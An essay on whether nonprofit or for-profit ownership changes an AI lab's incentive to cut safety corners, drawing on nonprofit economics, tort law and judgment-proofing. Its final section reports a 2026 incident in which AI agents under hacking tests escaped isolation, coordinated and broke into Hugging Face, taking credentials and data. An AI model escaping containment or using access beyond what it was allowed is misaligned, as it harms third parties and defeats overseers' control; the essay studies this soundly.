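# Nonprofit and for-profit ownership of AI labs, and the incentive to cut corners on safety

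## What separates a nonprofit AI lab from a for-profit one?

AI labs are organisations that train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the leading labs are companies with shareholders, a few smaller ones are nonprofits, and two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, mix elements of both. People disagree about whether the kind of owner affects how carefully a lab works. The disagreement is easiest to follow by asking who gains if a lab releases a newly trained model now instead of spending three more months testing whether, say, it helps people break into computer networks.

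If a for-profit lab releases a model three months early, the extra profit ultimately belongs to its shareholders, including any staff who hold shares. They gain whether the company pays the money out or keeps it and the share price rises, and a head start over rivals may be worth even more to them. At a nonprofit lab, the same money would go into the lab's budget, and nobody could claim a share of it. The managers might still want the early release for the prestige or the bigger budget.

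The early release may also do harm, and the lab will bear only part of it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that three more months of testing would cost the lab $100 million in profit and prevent $400 million of expected harm. Suppose too that only $50 million of that harm would fall on the lab, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the rest would fall on strangers. The lab can then expect to gain $50 million by skipping the tests, although the expected harm is four times the profit it saves. The $350 million is an externalised safety cost, which means harm from an unsafe system that falls on people other than the lab, its owners and its paying customers. Cutting safety corners means spending less time, money or computing power on preventing harm than the lab would if it bore all the harm itself. By this definition, the lab in the example is cutting a corner, but a lab that declines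 to spend $100 million to prevent $10 million of harm is not.

The argument for donor-funded labs is that nobody at such a lab is entitled to the $100 million, which removes one reason to skip the tests. One objection is that if a lab publishes its research, profit-seeking rivals can more easily build something similar and release it without the tests. Another is that frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) costs more than donors give, so a lab that turns investors away will not build the models that matter most.

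### A surplus but no owners

A nonprofit may charge for what it does, take in more than it spends and pay its staff, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers and economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), adds that any surplus has to go back into the organisation's purposes. US tax law forbids a charity to pay its managers more than is reasonable for the job, but a reasonable salary for running a large organisation can be very good, so managers can still benefit financially when a nonprofit grows.

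A nonprofit also has no owners in the ordinary sense. The owner of a business is entitled to whatever money is left after the bills are paid, has a say in who runs the business, and can sell both rights. Nobody holds all these rights in a nonprofit. Its directors run it but cannot sell their seats, and if a charity closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable use. OpenAI began this way in 2015. The economist Luigi Zingales explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) that it was a tax-exempt organisation that relied on large donations and had no owners or shareholders, only a board responsible for ensuring that its work served the public.

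Donors paid for that work. A donor gives money to a lab and receives no share of its profits or assets, while an investor gives money in exchange for a claim on the lab's future profits or value. Elon Musk was a donor to OpenAI, because he gave money to a nonprofit and got no shares for it, though journalists sometimes call him an early investor.

Two hybrids of the nonprofit and the ordinary company matter here. One is the capped-profit company, OpenAI's form from 2019 to 2025, in which a nonprofit had control and investors' returns had an upper limit. The earliest investors could receive at most a hundred times what they had put in, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Zingales thought this limit so high that he called it an "almost infinite return". Until investors reach the cap, an extra dollar of profit goes to them just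 as it would in any other company, so they have the same reason to want an early release. That reason fades only past the cap.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It can pay out all its profits, and the form itself does not take away shareholders' power to elect directors. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, has been one since October 2025.

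### Profits, control and duties

The law distinguishes between who receives a lab's profits, who appoints its board, and what its directors must legally pursue. Calling a lab a nonprofit, or saying that a nonprofit controls it, conflates the three.

In an ordinary company, shareholders hold the power over directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023 to describe the company's governance, explains how this works. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only ones who can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, which gives them the same financial interest as the shareholders. Whatever a director privately thinks about three more months of testing, the shareholders who can remove that director would pay for the delay.

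Yet companies often separate control from the claim on profits, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. Many founders issue different classes of shares so that they can sell most of the claim on profits to the public and keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of all companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shielding a board from shareholders therefore gives someone else control, and whether the board is cautious depends on who that is and what they want.

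Directors' duties are harder to define than profits or votes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that when safety and profit conflict in an ordinary company, the norm in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, is to put shareholders' returns first. But they also cite the business judgment rule, under which courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care. A for-profit board that chose the three months of testing would probably face little legal risk. Elections, pay and the share price put much more pressure on it than the courts do.

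In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's bid for Twitter to illustrate what a PBC's directors' duty adds. The offer was so far above what advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest too. Anthropic has given two accounts of how firm this obligation is. In 2023 it wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the interests of stockholders, of the public purpose and of people whom the company affects. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the document with which it registered its shares for sale to the public, the company describes itself as "required to balance" them. Under either account, the directors decide how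 much weight to give each interest, and a member of the public harmed by an early release could not sue them for choosing badly, because that right belongs to stockholders.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation can use the public as a mere pretext for making money, and that little in the law would stop it. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre for the study of nonprofits, was asked on the same podcast as Zingales what the form amounts to, and said, "It's good PR." That seems slightly too harsh, because the form protects directors who already want to run the tests, as the Twitter case suggests. It does much less to make unwilling directors run them.

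A company can also drop the duty without a change of ownership. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI, the lab Musk founded in 2023, became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, within about a month of incorporating as a standard for-profit company. xAI ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

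Nonprofit directors have a stricter duty on paper than for-profit directors, since they must pursue the organisation's purpose and have no shareholders' returns to weigh against it. Enforcing that duty falls mainly to state attorneys general. Chan Loui explained that for OpenAI this meant Delaware, where it had formed its legal entities, and California, where it held nearly all its charitable assets. An attorney general can seek to replace directors who betray the purpose, but Chan Loui doubted that they would face penalties beyond removal and agreed that the duty was weak in practice. A nonprofit's board also typically picks its own successors, which frees it from investors who want an early release but may leave nobody close at hand to object if the board itself wants one.

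### Who owns and controls the main labs

The table below shows how the labs stood in December 2026. OpenAI's entry uses the October 2025 shareholdings in the company's *Our structure*, which has no later breakdown. The figures for Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, come from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which the law professor Lévesque classes as a traditional for-profit corporation in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026), whose shares trade on the Nasdaq.

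Ai2, EleutherAI and LawZero are nonprofits. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, as a research institute in Seattle. EleutherAI grew out of an online group of volunteers who wanted to build language models in the open. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a safety-focused lab, in Montreal in 2025.

| Lab | Who receives the profits | Who chooses the board | What the directors must pursue |
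|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shareholders: the OpenAI Foundation (26%), Microsoft (about 27%), staff and other investors (47%) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director | Public purpose and shareholders' returns (PBC) |
| Anthropic | Shareholders, among them Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold most of the votes for the other three | Public purpose and shareholders' returns (PBC) |
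| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for the founders' shares | Shareholders' returns |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Shareholders' returns |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Shareholders' returns |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Alibaba's shareholders | Shareholders vote, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | The company's interests, as a for-profit |
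| Ai2, EleutherAI, LawZero | Nobody | No shareholders; nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors | The nonprofit's stated purpose |

At xAI, Musk would decide on the three-month delay or could replace the people deciding, and he is also a very large shareholder. Axios reported that he held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it went public, and his Class B shares are enough to elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its registration document. He could order a delay against the wishes of every other shareholder, and would bear a good part of the cost.

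At Anthropic, the shareholders, including the founders, would bear the whole cost. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chose most of the directors. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry a claim on profits but normally no vote. Anthropic is therefore a for-profit company in terms of who receives the money, but it has a more unusual way of choosing its board.

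OpenAI is the hardest case to classify, because the nonprofit that appoints the board is also a large shareholder. Based on the October 2025 figures, a delay that cost the company $100 million in profit would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $26 million. The nondistribution constraint bars the Foundation's directors from keeping that money, but they could spend it on the Foundation's causes, which include disease research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its stake at the end of 2025 at about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand, so nearly everything it can now give away depends on the value of OpenAI, whose releases it can delay.

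## Why might donor funding weaken the motive to cut corners?

In most markets, a business that skimps on quality loses customers, because people can compare products, bargain over terms and complain if they get less than they paid for. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, pointed out in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* that customers in some trades can do very little of this, a problem he called contract failure. Residents of a nursing home may be too frail to judge their care or to look for another home, and the insurer that often pays the bill has less at stake than they do. A donor to famine relief abroad knows even less about what the money provides, because the food goes to strangers in another country.

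The owner of such a business can cut staff, pocket the savings and expect few complaints. Hansmann argued that the nondistribution constraint makes this less tempting. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes the constraint as a second, broader contract on top of the one with each customer, in which the organisation commits itself to spending everything it earns on the service. Hansmann admitted that this protection was crude and that an organisation without owners might be wasteful. Customers would prefer one only if they worried more about cheating than about waste.

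In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), Ira Ellman objected that Hansmann had grouped donors with customers. Ellman argued that contract failure explains why donors want a nonprofit, but that nonprofits which serve their own customers solve a different problem. In AI, a company that pays for a model can test it and switch to a competitor if it writes bad code. A donor who pays a lab to be careful is buying something for other people, much like a donor to famine relief, and cannot easily check whether the lab has delivered it.

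### Why a selfish founder might give up the profits

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, the economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) supplied the mathematical model that Hansmann had not. They deliberately made the case for nonprofits harder by assuming that founders care only about themselves. They argue that even a selfish founder can have reason to start an organisation whose profits nobody may take home, because customers will pay more to someone who has less to gain from cheating them.

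In the model, a founder chooses between nonprofit and for-profit status, then sells a product at an agreed price. After being paid, the founder decides how much effort, E, to put into cutting costs. This effort saves K(E) dollars, with each extra unit saving less than the one before. It also lowers quality by mE, where m is what customers lose for each unit of effort. Customers may notice the loss, but they cannot prove it in court. For example, parents can see that a school has replaced good teachers with cheaper ones, but have no contract that forbids it.

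The two forms differ only in what the founder can do with the surplus. The founder of a for-profit can take it as cash, while the founder of a nonprofit can take it only as perks, such as a better office, free meals, shorter days or longer holidays. Most people would rather have the cash, so a dollar of perks is worth d dollars to the founder, where d is less than 1.

If we measure effort so that one unit is as unwelcome as losing a dollar, a for-profit founder keeps cutting costs until one more unit of effort would save exactly a dollar. This happens when K'(E) = 1, where K'(E) is the saving from one more unit. A nonprofit founder values each dollar saved at only d dollars, where d is less than 1, and so stops when dK'(E) = 1. Because each additional unit of effort saves less than the one before, the nonprofit founder stops at a lower level of effort.

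Suppose that effort E saves K(E) = 4√E dollars, and that d = 0.5. Each small increase in effort then saves 2/√E dollars per unit of effort. The for-profit founder stops at E = 4, having saved $8, and the nonprofit founder stops at E = 1, having saved $4. Customers of the for-profit lose four times as much quality as customers of the nonprofit.

Customers also anticipate the temptation to cut quality. They know whether they are dealing with a nonprofit or a for-profit, and they lower the price they are willing to pay by the loss they expect. A for-profit founder therefore gets a lower price from the start. Choosing the nonprofit form avoids most of that discount, but it makes every dollar of surplus worth only 50 cents to the founder, including surplus that has nothing to do with cutting quality.

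Let S be the surplus before the loss of quality and the cost savings, and let m be the dollars customers lose per unit of effort. The for-profit founder gets S + 8 − 4m in cash and spends 4 units of effort, which leaves S + 4 − 4m. The nonprofit founder has S + 4 − m to spend on perquisites. Half of that, less 1 unit of effort, is 0.5S + 1 − 0.5m. The nonprofit is the better choice only if m is greater than (0.5S + 3)/3.5, which is 1.14 when S is $2 and 3.71 when S is $20. The table shows both cases when m is $1.20.

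| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on cutting costs | 4 | 1 |
| Costs saved | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Discount customers demand for lower quality | $4.80 | $1.20 |
| Final surplus if S is $2 | $5.20 | $4.80 |
| What that is worth to the founder, less effort | $1.20 | $1.40 |
| Final surplus if S is $20 | $23.20 | $22.80 |
| What that is worth to the founder, less effort | $19.20 | $10.40 |

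The selfish founder does slightly better with the nonprofit when the surplus is small, but when it is large, choosing the nonprofit would mean giving up almost half the value of the business to avoid a discount of a few dollars. Glaeser and Shleifer prove more generally that the more profitable the business, the more customers must care about hidden quality before a founder will choose the nonprofit form. (The main text of their 2001 paper misprints the direction of this result, but the proof in the appendix is correct.) They conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Frontier AI labs, some of which investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, are very far from the small-surplus case that favours the nonprofit.

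In their published paper, the founder instead chooses the level of quality directly, and shoddy work hurts the founder's reputation or conscience rather than taking effort. The nonprofit still delivers higher quality because, in both versions, the founder weighs money against something other than money, and the nondistribution constraint reduces only the money.

The commitment also has to last, because customers would have no reason to pay the higher price if the founder of a nonprofit could collect it and then convert to a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts what a converted organisation can do with its profits, though they acknowledged some abuses. A lab can also bring in investors without abolishing the nonprofit, as OpenAI did with its capped-profit company.

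Founders can also reassure customers in other ways. A for-profit with a reputation to protect may be careful because shoddy work would lose it future sales. Diamond sellers are for-profit businesses, but a nonprofit, the Gemological Institute of America, certifies many of their stones. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that the institute's nonprofit status reassures buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. Under this arrangement, the organisation that does the checking has a weaker profit motive, and the seller remains free to raise capital.

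### What a donation changes

So far, a dollar of perquisites has been worth 50 cents no matter how many the founder already has. More realistically, the value falls as the founder gets more, since a second office is less useful than the first. Glaeser and Shleifer assume this before they introduce donors, and it gives donations an effect of their own.

Suppose a nonprofit receives a large, unconditional gift, and its founder can now afford so many perks that the next dollar is worth only 25 cents to them. Cutting costs becomes less attractive, so the founder stops at E = 0.25 instead of 1. The loss of quality falls by three quarters, even though the donor could not have enforced a request for better quality.

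The same gift to a for-profit makes its founder richer but leaves the stopping point at E = 4, because each extra dollar saved is still a dollar of cash. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that a very rich owner might eventually stop caring about money too, but they expect this to happen much more slowly than with perquisites, because cash can buy anything. In their model, donors therefore have a reason to favour nonprofits even without a tax deduction.

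In the model, income from any source makes a nonprofit more careful, whether or not it comes from donations. An extra million dollars from sales reduces the value of the next dollar to the nonprofit as much as a million-dollar gift does. Glaeser and Shleifer show that donors respond by giving a dollar less for each dollar that comes from elsewhere, and they offer this as a possible reason why state-funded universities have attracted fewer gifts. In the model, the combination of nonprofit status and plenty of money protects quality, and a nonprofit lab that sold subscriptions could have both.

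But an AI lab may never have as much money as it can use. Glaeser and Shleifer noticed that some nonprofits with large endowments deliberately keep themselves short of cash, for instance by spending only 5% of the endowment a year, to show donors that another gift would still make a difference. An AI lab doesn't need such rules, because it can spend almost any amount on computing power. If the people in charge want more computing power nearly as much as they want money, d is close to 1. In the worked example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the nonprofit's effort at cutting costs from 1 to 3.24, compared with 4 for the for-profit.

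### When strangers bear the harm

Glaeser and Shleifer's result depends on three conditions: cutting quality must hurt the buyer, bring in money, and hurt the founder in some non-financial way. They had schools, hospitals and theatres in mind, not AI. This section applies their model to AI, so the results below are not theirs.

The lab in the earlier example stood to gain $50 million, after lawsuits and lost customers, by skipping three months of safety tests, while most of the harm fell on strangers. The model assumes that one person, here the founder, enjoys the lab's whole surplus. A for-profit founder therefore gains the full $50 million. At a nonprofit, both the extra income and the lawsuits affect a budget that the founder can enjoy only as perquisites, so with d = 0.5 the gain is worth $25 million. That is still a gain, so a founder who cares about nothing else will skip the tests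 under either form.

The nonprofit form changes the decision only if the founder cares about something besides money. Suppose the founder would pay $30 million to avoid the guilt of knowingly releasing an unsafe model. The nonprofit founder now runs the tests, but the for-profit founder still doesn't. The nondistribution constraint thus allows a modest concern about safety to change the decision, but it doesn't create that concern.

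The weakening also doesn't depend on how much harm the cost-cutting does. In the worked example, a selfish nonprofit founder stops at E = 1 whether the harm per unit of effort, m, is $1 or $1,000. If the founder bore all the harm as well as the effort, and kept the savings as cash, the right place to stop would be where K'(E) = 1 + m. With m = 1 that is E = 1, the same as the nonprofit's choice. With m = 3 it is E = 0.25, so the nonprofit puts four times as much effort into cutting costs as it should. When the harm is very small, the nonprofit is too cautious. For the largest dangers that people fear from AI, a nonprofit run by selfish people would still cut corners on safety, although less than a for-profit would.

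Moving the harm from customers to strangers has a bigger effect on which founders choose the nonprofit form. Customers who aren't harmed by a lab's carelessness have no reason to demand a lower price, so a for-profit founder no longer loses money because they expect the lab to cut corners. In the worked example, the for-profit is now worth S + 4 to its founder and the nonprofit is worth 0.5S + 1, so the for-profit is worth more however large m is. A selfish founder would therefore never start a nonprofit, even though a nonprofit would still cut fewer corners.

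Even a founder who cares about strangers gains nothing from the nonprofit form alone, because they could run a for-profit just as carefully and keep the profits. The founder may still have good reason to choose a nonprofit, such as to bind successors or to earn the trust of people who would refuse to work for an ordinary company or give it money.

Donors can therefore take the place of customers who would have paid extra for quality. If donors give only to nonprofits, and each extra dollar of perquisites is again worth 50 cents to the founder, a selfish founder in the worked example will choose the nonprofit form if the gift exceeds S + 6. That threshold is $8 when S is $2 and $26 when S is $20. In the second case, the for-profit would have had a surplus of $28. Donors must nearly match what the founder could have earned, which is manageable for a small research group but very hard for a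 frontier lab. The donors must also want safety rather than, say, a famous laboratory.

The argument is weakest when the reward for cutting corners isn't money. The law allows a nonprofit's managers to enjoy being first, and a nonprofit researcher who builds the most capable AI model in the world gets the same prizes, invitations and place in history as a for-profit one. If prestige is the only reward, d no longer discounts it, and both founders stop at E = 4. If half the reward is money and half is prestige, the nonprofit founder stops at E = 2.25. Whether the nondistribution constraint makes an AI lab much more careful therefore depends on how much of the race is about money, and the model can't be used to estimate that.

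### What takes the place of profit?

Some critics think that Hansmann's argument fails even for nursing homes. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, notes that providing poor quality usually takes less work as well as less money. The manager of a nonprofit cannot keep the money saved, but still benefits from working less. The article argues that it is therefore a mistake to compare how much nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating, because both gain something and so both will cheat. Since customers can see prices but not quality, the price falls until organisations of either kind can offer only the worst quality.

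The third condition in Glaeser and Shleifer's model is that cutting quality takes effort or disturbs the founder's peace of mind. A nonprofit founder stops cutting sooner than a for-profit one because the money no longer makes up for that burden. If cutting quality saves effort, and the founder has no conscience or reputation to worry about, nothing makes either founder stop. This seems a serious problem for AI safety, because testing is laborious. Skipping three months of tests saves a lab's staff three months of work, and the nondistribution constraint doesn't reduce that part of the temptation.

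The critique applies less to founders who have a conscience. If the guilt or lost reputation from a bad release outweighs the work saved by cutting corners, a founder is again weighing money against something they want to avoid, so one who values money less will be more careful. The 2026 article therefore shows that nonprofit status is not enough to make a careless manager careful, but not that it makes no difference to a manager who already has some reason to take care.

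The article also argues that customers can't use nonprofit status to identify honest providers. It accepts that nonprofits must give away some of their resources, and that this makes some of their dealings trustworthy, but customers usually can't tell which ones. Adopting the form also proves little about the founder, since an inefficient and untrustworthy founder gives up even less by doing so than a capable and honest one, presumably because there was less profit to lose. This matters to donors to an AI lab because a founder with no realistic prospect of a profitable product gives up little by renouncing profits.

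The law professor Shaviro (1997), in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, thought that Hansmann's theory did not explain who works for nonprofits and what they want. Curbing the profit motive, he wrote, "initially leaves us with a black box", because we still don't know which motives remain. He tested the theory on car repair, where contract failure is severe because most drivers cannot judge whether they need $2,000 of engine work, and many suspect that they don't. Yet Shaviro knew of no nonprofit garages. He thought that customers would think a nonprofit garage was a scam, or would expect mechanics with no interest in profit to be slow and careless.

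Shaviro attributed the success of nonprofits in fields such as scholarship, charity and public radio to the people these fields attract, who care about the work and often accept lower pay. Customers and donors know that such people exist and can imagine what will motivate them when profit doesn't. The nonprofit form also reassures staff that their sacrifice won't simply enrich an owner. In this respect, AI safety research is much more like scholarship than like car repair. But so is the research that makes AI models more capable, and a lab full of people who love that work may have plenty of motives to release early even without shareholders.

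Hwang and Lund build a fuller theory from similar ideas, starting with organisations that contract failure can't explain. A foundation owns 99.9% of the German car-parts maker Mahle, and nonprofits control IKEA and the brewer Carlsberg, although customers can easily judge the quality of furniture or beer. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, their essay summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, mentions dental practices as an opposite case, since most are for-profit even though patients know much less than dentists. Parents and patients can also now consult rankings of universities and hospitals that barely existed when Hansmann wrote.

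Hwang and Lund ask how these organisations manage without shareholders to monitor managers, and answer that a clear purpose can replace much of that oversight. Managers can use it to decide what to do when aims conflict. The clothing company Patagonia, which exists to "save our home planet", has expanded its repair and second-hand business knowing that this will reduce sales of new clothes. Purpose also motivates people. Hwang and Lund cite research which finds that bonuses can weaken the desire to do a job well for its own sake, and a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms which linked a clear and authentic purpose to better financial performance. They argue that a nonprofit finds it easier to convince staff that its purpose is authentic, because it cannot hand the results of their work to shareholders.

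Nonprofits may attract managers who believe in the organisation's purpose, which is the best available reply to the charge that nonprofit managers will shirk. Such people want to work hard, and in Glaeser and Shleifer's model they would suffer more personally from doing bad work. The nondistribution constraint would then both make money matter less and attract people who care more about other things. Hwang and Lund do not claim that nonprofits are generally more efficient, and they point out that freedom from shareholders can protect waste as well as purpose. Their theory concerns organisations funded mainly by sales, among which they count Anthropic and OpenAI, so it applies only indirectly to a lab funded by donations.

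A strong sense of purpose will make a lab safer only if the purpose requires safety. In a 2022 tax filing, OpenAI described its mission as to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity". An employee who fully believes in this mission could still conclude that the world needs the benefits quickly, or that OpenAI must build the technology before someone less responsible does. The mission can therefore motivate people to work on building AI as well as on testing it.

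Hwang and Lund's last mechanism is that staff who believe in the organization's purpose will hold its leaders to it. Their main example is the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 730 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. Hwang and Lund attribute the crisis mostly to personal friction, not to the struggle between safety and profit that many journalists saw, and they think the employees rescued the mission from a misguided board. They contrast this with Amazon, which refused in 2018 when more than 450 employees asked it to stop selling facial recognition software to the police.

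The comparison supports their theory less than it seems to. As Hwang and Lund note, OpenAI's employees could receive shares in its for-profit company, so the people who signed the letter had money at stake as well as a mission. They were asking for the return of a chief executive under whom the business was thriving, whereas Amazon's employees were asking their company to give up revenue. A better test of purpose would be if the staff of a nonprofit lab demanded a delay that went against their own interests.

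## Who pays when an AI lab cuts corners?

If courts could make AI labs pay for all the harm they cause, it would matter much less who owned the labs. The lab in the first example would expect to pay for the full $400 million of harm instead of $50 million, so even shareholders who cared only about money would want it to spend $100 million on tests. The argument for donor funding therefore depends on how much of the harm labs don't pay for.

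Customers can punish a careless lab by leaving, but many of the people AI may harm aren't customers. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue, but they would have to find out which model the criminal used and persuade a court that the crime would have failed without it. Other harms are too small for any one person to sue over, even if millions of people suffer them. Some harms would be so large that the lab could not pay the damages.

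### When a lab can't afford the damage

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people have too little reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than they own, because they cannot lose more than that.

Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm to strangers. The precaution prevents $50 million of harm on average, so it is well worth the money. But a lab with assets of $100 million can lose no more than that, however high the damages. If it skips the precaution, its expected loss is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, half what the precaution costs.

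The victims bear the other $45 million of expected harm. The lab will take the precaution only if the people in charge care enough about that harm to make up the missing $5 million, which means valuing each dollar of it at more than about 11 cents.

Ownership affects this decision only if it changes how the people in charge weigh strangers' losses against the lab's money. If a dollar in a nonprofit's budget is worth 50 cents to its founder, as in the example based on Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the threshold falls by half, to about 6 cents.

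The lab's wealth matters too, and a nonprofit with little money is no better able to pay court-ordered damages than a small company. The table shows how much weight the founder must give to each dollar of harm the lab won't pay for before the lab takes the precaution.

| Lab's assets | What it expects to pay if it skips the precaution | Weight needed at a for-profit | Weight needed at a nonprofit |
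|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 18 cents | 9 cents |
| $100 million | $5 million | 11 cents | 6 cents |
| $150 million | $7.5 million | 6 cents | 3 cents |
| More than $200 million | More than $10 million | None | None |

A for-profit with $150 million needs less concern for strangers to keep it from cutting corners than a nonprofit with $20 million does, because it has more to lose. This puts donor-funded labs at a disadvantage, since investors usually supply far more money than donors do. A nonprofit that rents its computers and spends donations as they arrive may own almost nothing that a court could take.

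The largest labs could easily pay $1 billion, since the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI alone is worth more than $100 billion. But people who worry that AI could help someone start a pandemic have much larger losses in mind. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most 5% of it, and probably much less, because most of the company's value would depend on investors' hopes for future profits, which such a disaster would largely destroy.

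Even a lab that can pay for the harm it causes has less incentive to take precautions if victims have trouble proving their case. If victims of the $1 billion accident could prove their case only one time in five, the richest lab would expect to pay $10 million, which is what the precaution costs. If they could prove it only one time in ten, the lab would save money by skipping the precaution.

Shavell also found that judgment-proof people buy too little insurance. Full cover for the $1 billion accident would cost at least $50 million, but the lab with $100 million has only $5 million of its own expected losses to insure against. If the law required full cover and the insurer could check what the lab was doing, the precaution would cut the premium by about $50 million, far more than the precaution costs.

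Gabriel Weil, a law professor, recommends compulsory insurance for advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but he recognises that some disasters would be too large to insure. He proposes that courts account for these by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse, while the lab can still pay. Suppose the same carelessness creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1-in-10 chance of a minor accident. A court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident to make the lab bear that expected loss. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law.

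### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident of roughly this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

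OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what they obtained, including credentials for Hugging Face's systems, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face bore most of the immediate cost. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the company detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected systems, replacing credentials, bringing in forensic specialists and having staff work around the clock. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let software into their accounts. Doing so takes each user a few minutes, which is too small a loss to sue over. The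 agents also got into four other services.

Nobody has published an estimate of what all this cost in dollars. METR studied how the agents behaved, not the damage they did, and Hugging Face has given no total. The only available figure is for OpenAI's own investigation, which used 3 million hours on AI chips. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the cost of this at $4 million to $15 million, and adds that OpenAI might have taken the computing power from its research budget. Even $15 million is less than 0.01% of what the Foundation's stake was worth.

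Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power. The computing power was for researchers and developers working on cyber defence, so it would not have compensated Hugging Face directly. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. No payment has become public since.

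The judgment-proof problem cannot explain this outcome, because OpenAI could easily have paid for the repairs. Delangue saw the break-in as a problem for the whole industry. A victim who doesn't claim damages bears the loss, however rich the lab is.

OpenAI had several warnings. By its own account, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, staff found similar activity after a monitoring alert, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service that they had taken over. OpenAI shut it down, closed the holes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Four days later, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable",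 as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

A longer pause in July would have delayed some of OpenAI's research. By the definition used here, OpenAI cut a corner if the expected harm from resuming when it did outweighed that delay, and nobody has measured either. Still, it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have resumed so quickly if the systems at risk had all been its own customers' accounts.

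The profit motive only loosely explains this case. The agents were taking a safety test, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. A nonprofit frontier lab would also have to run such tests, and its researchers might be just as impatient to resume them.

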